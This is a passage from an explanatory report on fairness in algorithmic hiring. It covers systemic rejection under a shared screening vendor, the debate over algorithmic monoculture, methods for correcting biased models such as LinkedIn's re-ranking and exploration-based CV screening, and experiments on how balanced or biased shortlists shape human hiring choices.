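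The later checks on real applicants should have caught such cases. Either the checks missed them, pymetrics did not act on the results, or it tested in a way that hid them, and no published evidence shows which. Some clients also asked for changes to the standard process, and the auditors' conclusions do not apply to customised models. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

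The study cannot show what caused the disparities either. Sarah Bana, one of its authors, told Smith that the employees whose gameplay trained the models probably weren't very diverse, but the researchers had no data on those employees.

### Rejected from every position

Job applicants usually apply to several employers and expect each to decide independently. Systemic rejection means that an applicant is rejected for every position they apply for. In these data, it means that pymetrics did not recommend the applicant for any of those positions.

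Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one employer. An applicant scored twice by the same model gets the same score both times, but this happened to few people in the data. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics stores applicants' results and reuses them for any application within 330 days. If two models select for similar traits, a person who fails one will probably fail the other.

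Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. Some people would be this unlucky even if every decision were independent, so the researchers calculated how many to expect. For someone who applies for *k* positions with selection rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the chance of rejection from all of them would be

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ).

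If three positions pass 60%, 50% and 40% of applicants independently, the chance of being rejected from all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. The baseline averages this chance over all applicants with the same number of applications. The observed rate of systemic rejection was above the baseline for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if every model independently passed half of its applicants, about 6% of people with four applications would get no recommendation, and about 0.1% of those with ten.

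Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure for that group represents about 20 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it represents roughly 3,600 of 35,712 people. But 84% of applicants applied for only one pymetrics position, and the data don't include their results with other vendors.

### Is the shared vendor to blame?

Independence is a demanding baseline, because employers can agree about an applicant without sharing any software. Suppose every employer has its own recruiter, and half of all applicants are strong candidates who pass 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass 20% of the time. The average pass rate is 50%, so the baseline for four applications is 6%. The actual rate of systemic rejection would be

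½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ = 21%,

with no monoculture at all.

For a comparison in which one vendor did not screen everyone, Bommasani and colleagues used Kline and colleagues' correspondence audit of 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection in that audit was close to the baseline. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, against an expected 33.3%, and a statistical test found no significant departure from independence across the whole dataset. The researchers suggest that the excess systemic rejection at pymetrics may be specific to having one provider assess everyone.

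This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Bommasani and colleagues treated CVs as belonging to one applicant if they shared a name and certain other details, such as membership of a political club, even if their work histories differed. The fictitious applicants therefore lacked the lasting differences in ability and experience that would lead separate recruiters to reject the same real person. Their outcomes at different companies would look independent even if recruiters usually agree about real candidates. Some of the 108 companies probably also used screening software, so the benchmark is probably not purely human.

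The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of the clustering comes from the shared vendor. To find out, researchers would have to follow real applicants through employers that use different vendors, or none.

### Would applying more widely help?

An algorithm gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so researchers can run an experiment that would be impossible with human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues sampled 1,000 applicants and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 of its models, as if each person had applied everywhere. They got results for 939 applicants, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models.

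But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers limited each applicant's set to models that had assessed at least one person also assessed by a model the applicant had faced. This gave each applicant an average of 145 models, up from 1.23. They then drew models at random from each set. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. The true number may be higher, because two positions can share a model and a recommended applicant must still get past a human recruiter.

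These results may not carry over to tools that read CVs, and the records end in December 2022, before language-model screening became common. A monoculture of language models could be harder to spot because it could span products from different vendors. Bommasani and colleagues warn that such products can still reject the same people if they share training data or an underlying model.

### Is a monoculture wrong in itself?

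If many employers use the same screening tool and it shuts out Black applicants, the objection is that it discriminates. Philosophers disagree about whether such a tool wrongs the people it shuts out when they share no trait such as race.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an arbitrary hiring rule can wrong people when it is applied across much of an industry. They don't think an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone by itself. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being foolish, but the people she ignores can apply to other managers, who have different whims. If much of an industry uses the same algorithm, or several algorithms built on the same data, a quirk in it can cut a person off from a large share of the available jobs. That is a serious harm and needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. This can happen even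 when the people harmed don't share a race or sex and the algorithm satisfies all the usual fairness measures. Creel and Hellman would therefore make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, instead of trying to make every decision less arbitrary.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that employers' use of the same algorithm does not leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however firms choose. A second firm may also hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm's top choice is no longer available and its runner-up may now be top of the list.

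Hedden and Raghavan also question the claim that a monoculture is more likely to exclude an entire social group. The reasoning behind the claim is that one biased algorithm seems likelier than 90 that all share the same bias. But people can miss out without being ranked last by any firm. A candidate whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different first choice. Which system is riskier depends on the algorithms. If every algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out, while using many might not. If none does, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out completely, but a group could still be shut out if firms use different ones. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect in a monoculture. In the pymetrics study, for example, a single vendor's records exposed disparities at many employers.

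Their point about the number of jobs is correct, but in their model firms work their way down a complete ranking, so people near the middle are eventually considered. pymetrics instead recommends more than half of the roughly 2,400 applicants for a typical position. The employer will fill the job long before it runs out of recommended candidates, so it never considers anyone below the cut-off, and neither does the next firm with a similar model. The same number of people may find work, but the same individuals are rejected repeatedly.

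The main disagreement is over whether rejecting the same people everywhere is worse than spreading the rejections around. One reason to think it is worse is that people become less likely to get interviews the longer they are out of work, according to evidence cited by Bommasani and colleagues. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain qualifications and experience, and that a mixture of algorithms can also leave the same people jobless year after year. Their first point applies better to a tool that reads CVs than to one that scores how people play games and keeps the results for most of a year.

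Discrimination law offers little help to anyone who accepts Creel and Hellman's argument, because it protects people rejected for their race or sex but not those rejected for playing a balloon game unusually. The effect of systemic rejection on diversity depends on whether it falls more heavily on some groups, but the pymetrics paper reports it only for applicants as a whole.

### What employers fail to learn

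Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a monoculture may be worse at discovering good candidates. If firms use different algorithms, another firm may hire someone the first overlooked, and that person can prove their worth, whereas firms that share an algorithm all overlook the same people.

In one simulation, firms repeatedly hired from a pool of 100 candidates over 200 rounds, always choosing whoever looked best at the time. Firms with separate information hired better candidates overall and produced more evidence about who the best candidates were than firms that shared a single, equally good source. This could affect diversity, because employers tend to know least about candidates from groups they have rarely hired. In the Fortune 500 data that Li and colleagues studied, an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates it was less certain about chose a more diverse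 group.

A monoculture can overcome this weakness if its single algorithm combines all the information that the separate algorithms use. In the simulation, this version hired better candidates than any other. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build it, because the vendor might have to collect the opinions of every hiring manager the software was meant to replace. The simulation also assumes that every firm can see how well the other firms' hires perform, which real employers do not disclose.

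## Can a biased model be corrected, and what does it cost?

An employer can correct a biased screening model by changing the data it learns from, how it is trained, or the scores and rankings it produces. No correction prevents every way that past inequality can affect a recommendation. Most corrections also require the employer to know people's race or sex, which many employers don't record.

| Correction | Whose group the employer must know | What it can fix | What it leaves |
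|---|---|---|---|
| Removing attributes and proxies | Past applicants', to find the proxies | Direct use of the attribute, obvious proxies | Biased labels, weak proxies |
| Reweighting | Past applicants' | The average gap in biased labels | Selective labels |
| Penalty or constraint in training | Past applicants' | Gaps that arise through proxies, even weak ones | Selective labels |
| Recalibration by group | Everyone's | Scores that mean different things for different groups | Biased labels |
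| Group thresholds and re-ranking | Every new applicant's | Gaps between groups, whatever their source | The order within each group |
| Exploration | Nobody's | Selective labels, too few examples | Bias in the outcome itself |

### Changing the data

The simplest correction is to delete the protected attribute, but this can leave a gap between men and women. In September 2021 the Danish job portal Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender, and hid candidates' names and photos from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers found that women were still only 0.64 times as likely as men to appear among the 100 candidates its recommender listed for each job. They suggest that the model had learned from feedback given when recruiters could still see names and photos. Some of the gap may also reflect which jobs employers advertised, because the comparison covers everyone with a CV online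 and not just people suited to each job.

Deleting gender also made the bias harder to measure. Kaya and Bogers had to guess people's gender from their first names, using data from about 600,000 people who had stated theirs. The method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people, nearly always correctly.

Reweighting deletes no data and requires knowing only which group each past applicant belonged to. But, as explained earlier, it can do harm if the groups' success rates differed for reasons other than prejudice.

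### Changing the training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A fairness penalty adds a charge for unequal results:

total cost = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The employer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy it will give up to narrow the gap. Suppose one model is wrong about 20% of past applicants and has a 10-point gap in selection rates, while another is wrong about 22% and has a 2-point gap. Training picks the model with the lowest sum of the error rate and λ times the gap. With λ at 0.1, the sums are 21 and 22.2, so it picks the first model. With λ at 0.5, they are 25 and 23, so it picks the second. A fairness constraint works similarly, but training searches for the most accurate model whose gap is within a set maximum.

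A penalty can discourage the use of many weak proxies at once, including ones that nobody has identified. The apparent loss of accuracy can be misleading, though, because if the labels are biased, some of the penalized model's extra "mistakes" may be recommendations of qualified women whom the recruiters should have interviewed.

### Changing the scores

An employer can also adjust a model's output without changing the model, for example by setting a pass mark of 70 for men and 65 for women. A subtler method, recalibration, changes each group's scores until a given score predicts the same outcome in every group.

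In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) compared corrections that use gender with corrections that ignore it. They tested both on "People Also Viewed", a LinkedIn feature that suggests profiles to visitors. Women went on to make more connections than men with the same score, a gap of 13.3%, so the model was underrating women. Giving the model a large set of extra facts about members reduced the gap only to 13.1%, and the best gender-blind selection of features reduced it to 10.7%. Including gender as a feature reduced it to 2.8%, and recalibrating men's and women's scores separately closed it.

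The recalibrated model also ranked people slightly more accurately, and in a live test it raised clicks and other actions on the suggested profiles by 2%. Women accepted more of the connection requests they received (23.4%, up from 20.3%) and reported slightly fewer of them, although the researchers had worried that showing more women would expose them to unwanted contact. However, women replied to slightly fewer messages.

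This is good evidence that ignoring gender can make a model both less fair and less accurate. But it concerns which profiles are suggested, not who is hired. Recalibration also takes the recorded outcomes as correct, so if recruiters unfairly ignored women, a perfectly calibrated model would predict that they will keep doing so.

### How LinkedIn re-ranks candidates

The best-documented correction in recruiting is DetGreedy, the algorithm that Geyik and colleagues built for LinkedIn's recruiter search. It takes a finished ranking and reorders it so that the mix of men and women stays close to a target all the way down. LinkedIn's target is the mix among everyone who matches the recruiter's search. For each position *k*, the algorithm does the following:

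1. Multiply each group's target share by *k*. Rounded down, the result is the group's minimum number of places so far. Rounded up, it is the maximum.
2. If a group is below its minimum, give the place to that group's best remaining candidate.
3. Otherwise, give it to the best remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

With a target of 40% women, the minimum number of women in the top 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the top 10 is 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The example below applies these minimums to ten candidates whose scores favour men.

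| Position | Minimum women so far | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 94 | Man, 94 |
| 3 | 1 | Man, 92 | Woman, 89 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 91 | Man, 92 |
| 5 | 2 | Man, 90 | Woman, 85 |
| 6 | 2 | Woman, 89 | Man, 91 |
| 7 | 2 | Man, 88 | Man, 90 |
| 8 | 3 | Woman, 85 | Woman, 83 |
| 9 | 3 | Woman, 83 | Man, 88 |
| 10 | 4 | Woman, 80 | Woman, 80 |

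The top five now include two women instead of none. But if the model always scores men higher, women will get only the minimum number of places in every search, and men will get the first two.

Geyik and colleagues chose to correct the model's output because re-ranking works with any model, is easy to add to an existing system, and can run last, after other rules have removed candidates (such as people who already work for the recruiter's company). Re-ranking requires a gender for every candidate, which LinkedIn inferred. With four or more groups, it also can't always meet every group's minimum. If the targets are 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, and the two small groups take the first two places, then both large groups are due the third place, but only one can have it. The paper includes a more complicated algorithm that avoids this problem.

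Re-ranking also leaves the order within each group unchanged. At the firm with 800 male and 200 female applicants, where the model marked down applicants from women's colleges, a 20% target would give women 56 of the 280 interviews, up from about 31. But all 56 would go to the 100 women who had not attended a women's college, and none to the 100 who had.

### The live test, and LinkedIn's position since

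LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The share of searches that met the minimum for both sexes at every position rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 places, the worse-represented sex rose on average from about 77% of its target share to 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced re-ranking for all its recruiters.

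So the correction did not worsen anything LinkedIn measured, but the published results do not show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis, who propose shortlists chosen to complement the hiring manager's judgement, cite the test as an example of this uncertainty.

LinkedIn has since changed how it describes fairness. In 2018 it said that the top results should represent the qualified candidates. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report that by 2023 the default for its models was "equal AI treatment", which in recruiter search means calibrated scores. They classify re-ranking as "product equity", a separate decision about what the product should achieve, and concede that equal treatment alone may preserve existing inequalities.

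LinkedIn's "Diversity Nudges," another product-equity measure, leave the choice to the recruiter. According to SHRM's *New LinkedIn Features Help Recruiters Improve DEI Efforts*, they alert recruiters when a search is unbalanced by gender and suggest ways to widen it. For example, a recruiter looking for an electrical engineer might see a suggestion to add data analysis as a skill.

An outside audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), found less balanced results than LinkedIn had reported. The researchers collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches in New York and inferred gender mostly from first names. In nearly all the job-specific searches they analysed, women were underrepresented in the first 25 places, though the gap had almost vanished by about the 75th. In the 12 searches with the most complete data,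 the shortfall was significantly worse than LinkedIn's figure at 25, 50, 75 and 100 places. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 or 50.

DetGreedy's rounding could explain some of the shortfall. If 30% of the matching candidates are women, the target for 25 places is 7.5, but the algorithm rounds down and allows 7. That gives a skew of −0.07, much worse than the average of −0.011 that LinkedIn reported for 100 places. Behzad and colleagues subtracted the smallest skew any order could achieve, but not the largest skew DetGreedy permits.

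They also infer from the shrinking gap that LinkedIn probably still uses some correction based on gender. This is weak evidence, because the gender mix of any ranked list approaches that of the whole pool as more of the list is counted, and several of these pools had fewer than 200 people. The audit used a cheaper version of the product that hides some candidates, and LinkedIn may have changed its algorithm since 2019. The audit therefore shows that women were missing from the top of these lists but doesn't explain why.

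### Giving uncertain candidates a chance

None of these corrections lets an employer learn how the people it never interviewed would have done. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest using about 5% of sessions to display people the model lacks data on, but they give only a hypothetical example. Li and colleagues built a CV-screening model on the same principle, using records from the Fortune 500 firm described earlier.

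Their standard model ranks applicants by *p*, the predicted chance of a hire if interviewed. Their exploring model uses an *upper confidence bound*, an optimistic estimate that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = *p* + 1.96 × *B*

*B* is larger for applicants who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the training data. With only one feature, *x*, whose average is *m*, the formula is

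*B* = |*x* − *m*| / √(sum of (*x* − *m*)² over everyone in the training data).

The full version does the same for all features together.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 people, of whom 900 had business degrees (*x* = 0) and 100 had other degrees (*x* = 1). The average of *x* is 0.1, and the sum of squared deviations from it is 90. *B* is therefore 0.01 for a new applicant with a business degree and 0.095 for one with another degree.

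| Applicant | Predicted chance | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business degree | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Other degree | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The firm interviews the second applicant before the first, although the first looks like the safer choice. The bonus shrinks as the firm learns more. After 300 more interviews with people who have other degrees, the bonus would be 0.08 for that group and 0.04 for business graduates. If the prediction of 0.20 had proved right, the applicant with another degree would score 0.28 and the business graduate 0.34, so the business graduate would come first. If people with other degrees had done better than predicted, they could stay ahead because of their results.

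### What exploration did to the interview list

The researchers trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and applied them to nearly 40,000 from January 2018 to April 2019. Each model chose as many people as the firm's recruiters had. In this table, the hiring yield is the share of interviewed people who take a job at the firm. The models' yields are estimates.

| Selection method | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Hiring yield |
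|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | – |
| Human screeners | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 27% |
| Exploring model, blinded | 14.1% | 22.6% | 63.3% | slightly below 27% |
| Standard model with a quota | 18.6% | 23.7% | 57.7% | about 10% |

Exploration more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of interviews and nearly tripled the hiring yield, without a diversity target. Women's share rose from 34% to 38%, slightly less than it did under the standard model. The result does not depend on whether applicants accept their offers. When the researchers trained the models to predict only offers, the Black and Hispanic share was about 15% with exploration and under 2% without it.

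Although the exploring model's selections were more diverse, these figures imply that it selected Asian applicants at only 40% of the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants combined, far below the four-fifths threshold. The model also used race as an input, which the law restricts.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The models chose many people whom the firm had rejected, so Li and colleagues had to estimate the models' hiring yields indirectly, using three methods.

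The researchers first looked only at people the firm had interviewed. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters and compared the top half of its ranking with the top half of the exploring model's. Of the people whom only the exploring model ranked in the top half, 16.6% were offered a job and accepted it, compared with 6.3% of those whom only the imitating model ranked there.

The yields in the table come from the second approach, which uses interviewed people to stand in for similar people who were rejected. Suppose the model picks 20 applicants with a certain background, and recruiters interviewed two of them, their usual rate of one in ten. Each of the two counts for ten people. If one of them got the job, the estimate is that ten of the 20 would have. The estimate is valid only if recruiters weren't acting on useful information missing from the data. The comparison of strict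 and lenient screeners described earlier suggests they weren't.

The third approach studies borderline applicants, who got an interview only because the firm happened to assign them to a lenient screener. Those with high scores from the exploring model had a yield of 8.5%, against 6.3% for those with low scores, and were more often Black or Hispanic (9.8% against 6.9%). Both differences are in the expected direction, but the standard errors are large enough that either could be due to chance.

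These results come from a simulation on historical records, and no applicant got an interview because of the model. This matters for the diversity result as well as the yield. If the model picked 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed only five of them, the model could learn only from those five. A deployed model would learn from all 50, and its bonus for theatre graduates would shrink faster, so the 24.3% may be higher than a real employer would see after the first few months. The figure also describes interviews, and the paper does not report the make-up of the people the firm would have hired.

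### What blinding and quotas did

Li and colleagues also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' 9.4%. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%.

Blinding did this partly by changing who looked unusual. Most applicants were Asian, so a model that knew applicants' race gave Asian applicants small bonuses. When race was hidden, their less common degrees and work histories stood out. Blinding also stopped the model from giving Asian applicants less credit than others for attending a highly ranked university. Hiding race therefore moved interviews from some groups to others, in a direction that would have been hard to predict, rather than making the model neutral between them.

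The quota model kept information about race but had to match the mix of the applicant pool within each batch of 100 applications. Its yield was about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. Li and colleagues blame the rigid timing, which forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong the batch was. The timing can't fully explain the low yield, because even if none of those applicants had got a job, a 32% yield among the other 81% of interviewees would have produced an overall yield of 26%. Either the quota also worsened the choices among white and Asian applicants or the estimate is unreliable, so the result is weak evidence about quotas in general.

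### Is there a trade-off between diversity and quality?

If scores measure ability accurately, a firm that already picks the highest scorers can only lower average ability by picking anyone else. In the re-ranking example, the top five by score average 92.4, and the re-ranked top five average 91.0. A firm hiring five people would therefore accept an average score 1.4 points lower in order to hire two women. The difference would be zero for a firm hiring all ten, and larger if the groups' scores were further apart.

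Now suppose the labels were biased and every woman is really 5 points better than her score. The all-male top five still average 92.4, but the re-ranked five average 93.0, so the same re-ranking now improves quality. An employer who looked only at the scores would see a loss of 1.4 points in both cases and couldn't tell whether increasing diversity had lowered quality.

Missing labels create a different trade-off, between present and future hires. An exploring model selects some weaker candidates now to reveal which groups it has underrated. This may explain why its yield was 27%, compared with 32% for the standard model. The gap had disappeared by the end of the 16 months, although the estimates over time are too noisy to show a reliable difference at any point. If the less familiar groups had turned out to be weaker, the exploring model would have selected fewer people from them. In simulations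 where a group's applicants got worse, it sharply reduced the number it selected from that group.

A firm can also have room to improve both diversity and the quality of its hires because its current choices are poor. Li and colleagues' main finding is that the recruiters were passing over stronger candidates for weaker ones from the same groups. The study counts candidates as high quality if they received and accepted an offer, so any prejudice among the firm's interviewers would also affect the results. Later job performance would be a better measure, but only 180 of the firm's hires had usable ratings. Among them, the people recruiters were most likely to have picked were less likely to get the top rating. The exploring model's scores had no clear relationship with ratings, though they did predict promotion among 233 hires. There is therefore little sign that this firm's recruiters were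 giving up diversity to get better workers.

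## Why do balanced shortlists not always lead to balanced hiring?

Correcting a model changes who is on the shortlist, but a person usually decides whom to hire. If a firm adopts equal selection, so that every shortlist has as many women as men, its managers may still hire more men. Parasurama and Ipeirotis showed that this can happen even if the managers have no preference for either sex.

### How an unbiased manager can undo a balanced shortlist

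Their two-stage model assumes that men and women are equally able on average. First, an algorithm scores every applicant and shortlists equal numbers of men and women, which means setting a lower pass mark for women if fewer women apply. Then a manager scores everyone on the shortlist and hires the people she rates highest, applying the same standard to both sexes. The outcome depends on the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's, which is 1 if the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does and 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated.

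Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, the algorithm shortlists 20 people and the manager hires ten.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 70 | 30 |
| Ordinary shortlist (the 20 highest scores) | 14 | 6 |
| Equal-selection shortlist | 10 | 10 |
| Hired from the equal shortlist, correlation 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Hired from the equal shortlist, correlation 0 | 5 | 5 |

The equal shortlist contains the top seventh of the male applicants (ten men) and the top third of the female applicants (ten women). It replaces four men from the ordinary shortlist with four women who had lower scores. If the manager ranks everyone as the algorithm does, she puts those four women at the bottom. She then hires the same seven men and three women she would have hired from the ordinary shortlist, so women make up 30% of hires, the same as their share of applicants.

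If the manager's ratings are uncorrelated with the algorithm's scores, the lower pass mark for women doesn't hurt their chances. A woman with a modest score is as likely to impress the manager as anyone else on the shortlist, so on average half the hires are women. If the correlation is between 0 and 1, women's average share of hires falls between half and their share at a correlation of 1.

The 30% result also requires the manager to be fairly selective. If she hired 18 of the 20, she would have to take at least eight women, whatever she thought of them, because only ten of the candidates are men. In this example, the equal shortlist pushes the share of women hired above 30% once she hires more than about 14 people.

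The manager hires 70% of the men she sees and 30% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.43. Anyone who looked only at her decisions would probably suspect discrimination. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that firms may blame managers for a gap that the shortlisting rule created. One way to check whether the manager is biased is to compare men and women who got similar scores from the algorithm. If she is unbiased and the model's other assumptions hold, she should hire them at similar rates.

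The correlation between the algorithm's and the manager's scores also affects the quality of hires. If the scores are each as accurate as before but less correlated, candidates who score highly on both will be better on average, because the second score adds more information. But two accurate scores must be somewhat correlated, since both measure the same thing. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28.

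Unfortunately, the easiest ways to build a screening tool tend to increase the correlation between its assessments and managers' judgments. For example, a vendor that trains its model on managers' past choices is deliberately making the model's recommendations more like theirs.

### Estimates from eight technology firms

Parasurama and Ipeirotis applied the model to records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology firms. On average, 233 people applied for each job, 36 passed the initial screening, seven passed the first interview and two got an offer.

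The records show only who passed each stage, so the researchers estimated the scores. They trained one language model to predict from a CV who would pass the screening, and another to predict who would pass the first interview. The average correlation between the two sets of predictions was 0.43. They then simulated equal selection for jobs in which women were less than half of the applicants.

| Type of job | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among those chosen |
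|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Product and design | 0.44 | 33% | 50% | 43% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Customer service | 0.44 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 50% | 46% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

"Chosen" here means passing the first interview. Parasurama and Ipeirotis assume that the later interviews and the offer are unbiased, so women's share of the candidates stays the same from then until hiring. If managers favoured men in the final round, women would make up less than 41% of hires.

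The researchers say that equal selection works better in some jobs than others mainly because the correlation differs. Their figures suggest that the share of women among applicants matters more. Finance has the highest correlation in the table and legal work the lowest, but both start with 35% women and end up within a point of each other. In the researchers' regression across 254 jobs, a pool with 10 points more women led to about 10 points more women among those chosen. Raising the correlation by 0.1 from its average level reduced the share of women chosen by less than 2 points. Engineering gained the most from equal selection, 13 points, but it also started with the smallest share of women.

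The 41% figure may be too pessimistic, because the managers' agreement with the screening scores was probably lower than 0.43. The managers had interviewed the candidates and learned things that were not on their CVs, but the second language model could predict only the part of the managers' opinions that depended on the CV.

### Shortlisting people the manager will like

The proposed remedy is a complementary shortlist. It still has equal numbers of men and women, but it also uses predictions of what the manager will think of each candidate, and keeps the average prediction for the women close to the average for the men.

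Suppose two women are competing for the last place on a shortlist. The first has a screening score of 72 and a predicted score of 55 from the hiring manager. The second has scores of 70 and 68. Ordinary equal selection picks the first woman, who will probably be rejected at the interview. The complementary shortlist picks the second, who has a real chance of getting the job.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis compared this method with six others in simulations and found that it consistently led to the most women being hired. Demographic parity did slightly worse than no correction because recruiters at these firms were already advancing women at a higher rate than men.

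The evidence that the complementary shortlist reduces quality only slightly is weaker. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they generated artificial quality scores with various correlations to the algorithm's and manager's scores. The loss of quality was small, and smallest when neither the algorithm nor the manager was good at recognising quality. This is not very reassuring, because in that case an ordinary shortlist would not have selected well for quality either.

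The method can also close the gap between men and women by shortlisting men the manager will like less, as well as women she will like more. If she unfairly marks candidates down for career breaks, it will favour women who haven't had one. Managers may also resist a tool designed to depart from the usual screening, or change their behaviour once they know how it works. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite research in which people assumed that the beneficiaries of affirmative action were less competent, including those who hadn't needed it.

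### When people prefer one sex for a job

In that model, the women on the shortlist have lower scores and the manager has no preference. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested the opposite situation. The researchers wrote eight comparable biographies for each of 14 occupations and randomly gave each one a man's or a woman's name, so the women on a list were no weaker than the men. More than 4,900 online workers each saw one list and chose four people to recommend to a friend.

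When the list had four men and four women, the choices were close to chance in ten of the 14 occupations, including some in which few women work. The table shows the other four occupations and, for comparison, three of the ten.

| Occupation | Women in the actual workforce | Women among the people chosen | Significant bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | No |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% | No |
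| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% | No |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% | Yes |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% | Yes |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% | Yes |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% | Yes |

(Urologists and orthopaedic surgeons have the same percentage but different verdicts because the test also considers how the choices were spread. Six people chose no female urologists at all, when chance would predict one or two.)

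The preference for female obstetrician-gynaecologists was the strongest. If sex made no difference, about 1.4% of participants would choose all four women, but 16% did. This preference and the one for female nannies came mostly from female participants, and changing the proportion of women on the list did not remove either. In some other occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out. A firm whose managers are mostly of one sex might therefore get biased results in occupations where the experiment found no overall bias.

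Saying there was "no bias" in the other ten occupations is also too strong, because with 100 people per list, the experiment could easily have missed a preference of three or four percentage points.

### Changing the order of the list

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested DetGreedy, the re-ranking algorithm that LinkedIn used. They copied real profiles from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and made lists of seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. They then asked 1,079 online workers to pick four people for each of three tasks. Some workers saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order and some the re-ranked list. The table shows what share of the people they picked were women.

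| Task | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking helped women most with the first choice, which is the one that matters to a customer who hires only one person. It had much less effect on the total number of women chosen. Listing candidates in random order accounted for more than half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from not listing women near the bottom.

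Candidates' records made a bigger difference than the algorithm. For moving jobs, women on the re-ranked list got 61% of the first choices when they had better records than the men, but 12% when the men had completed far more tasks.

The researchers also swapped the candidates' sexes, keeping the order and the records the same. With TaskRabbit's order, the three minority candidates got 26.2% of all choices for moving jobs when they were men and 23.3% when they were women. For shopping and event staffing, they did better as women. Some participants said they had deliberately favoured one sex for one task and made up for it in another, which an employer that hires for only one kind of job cannot do.

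### Following biased advice

A shortlist often comes with scores or recommendations, which can influence the person choosing from it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured this influence with 528 online participants, who made 1,526 usable decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five men's CVs and choose three for interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him, so every remaining decision favoured one group by two to one.

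The AI was simulated. Its moderate version favoured one group about as strongly as three real embedding models had favoured white candidates in the researchers' tests. Its severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often participants chose mostly white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
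| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| The other group only | 9% | 14% |

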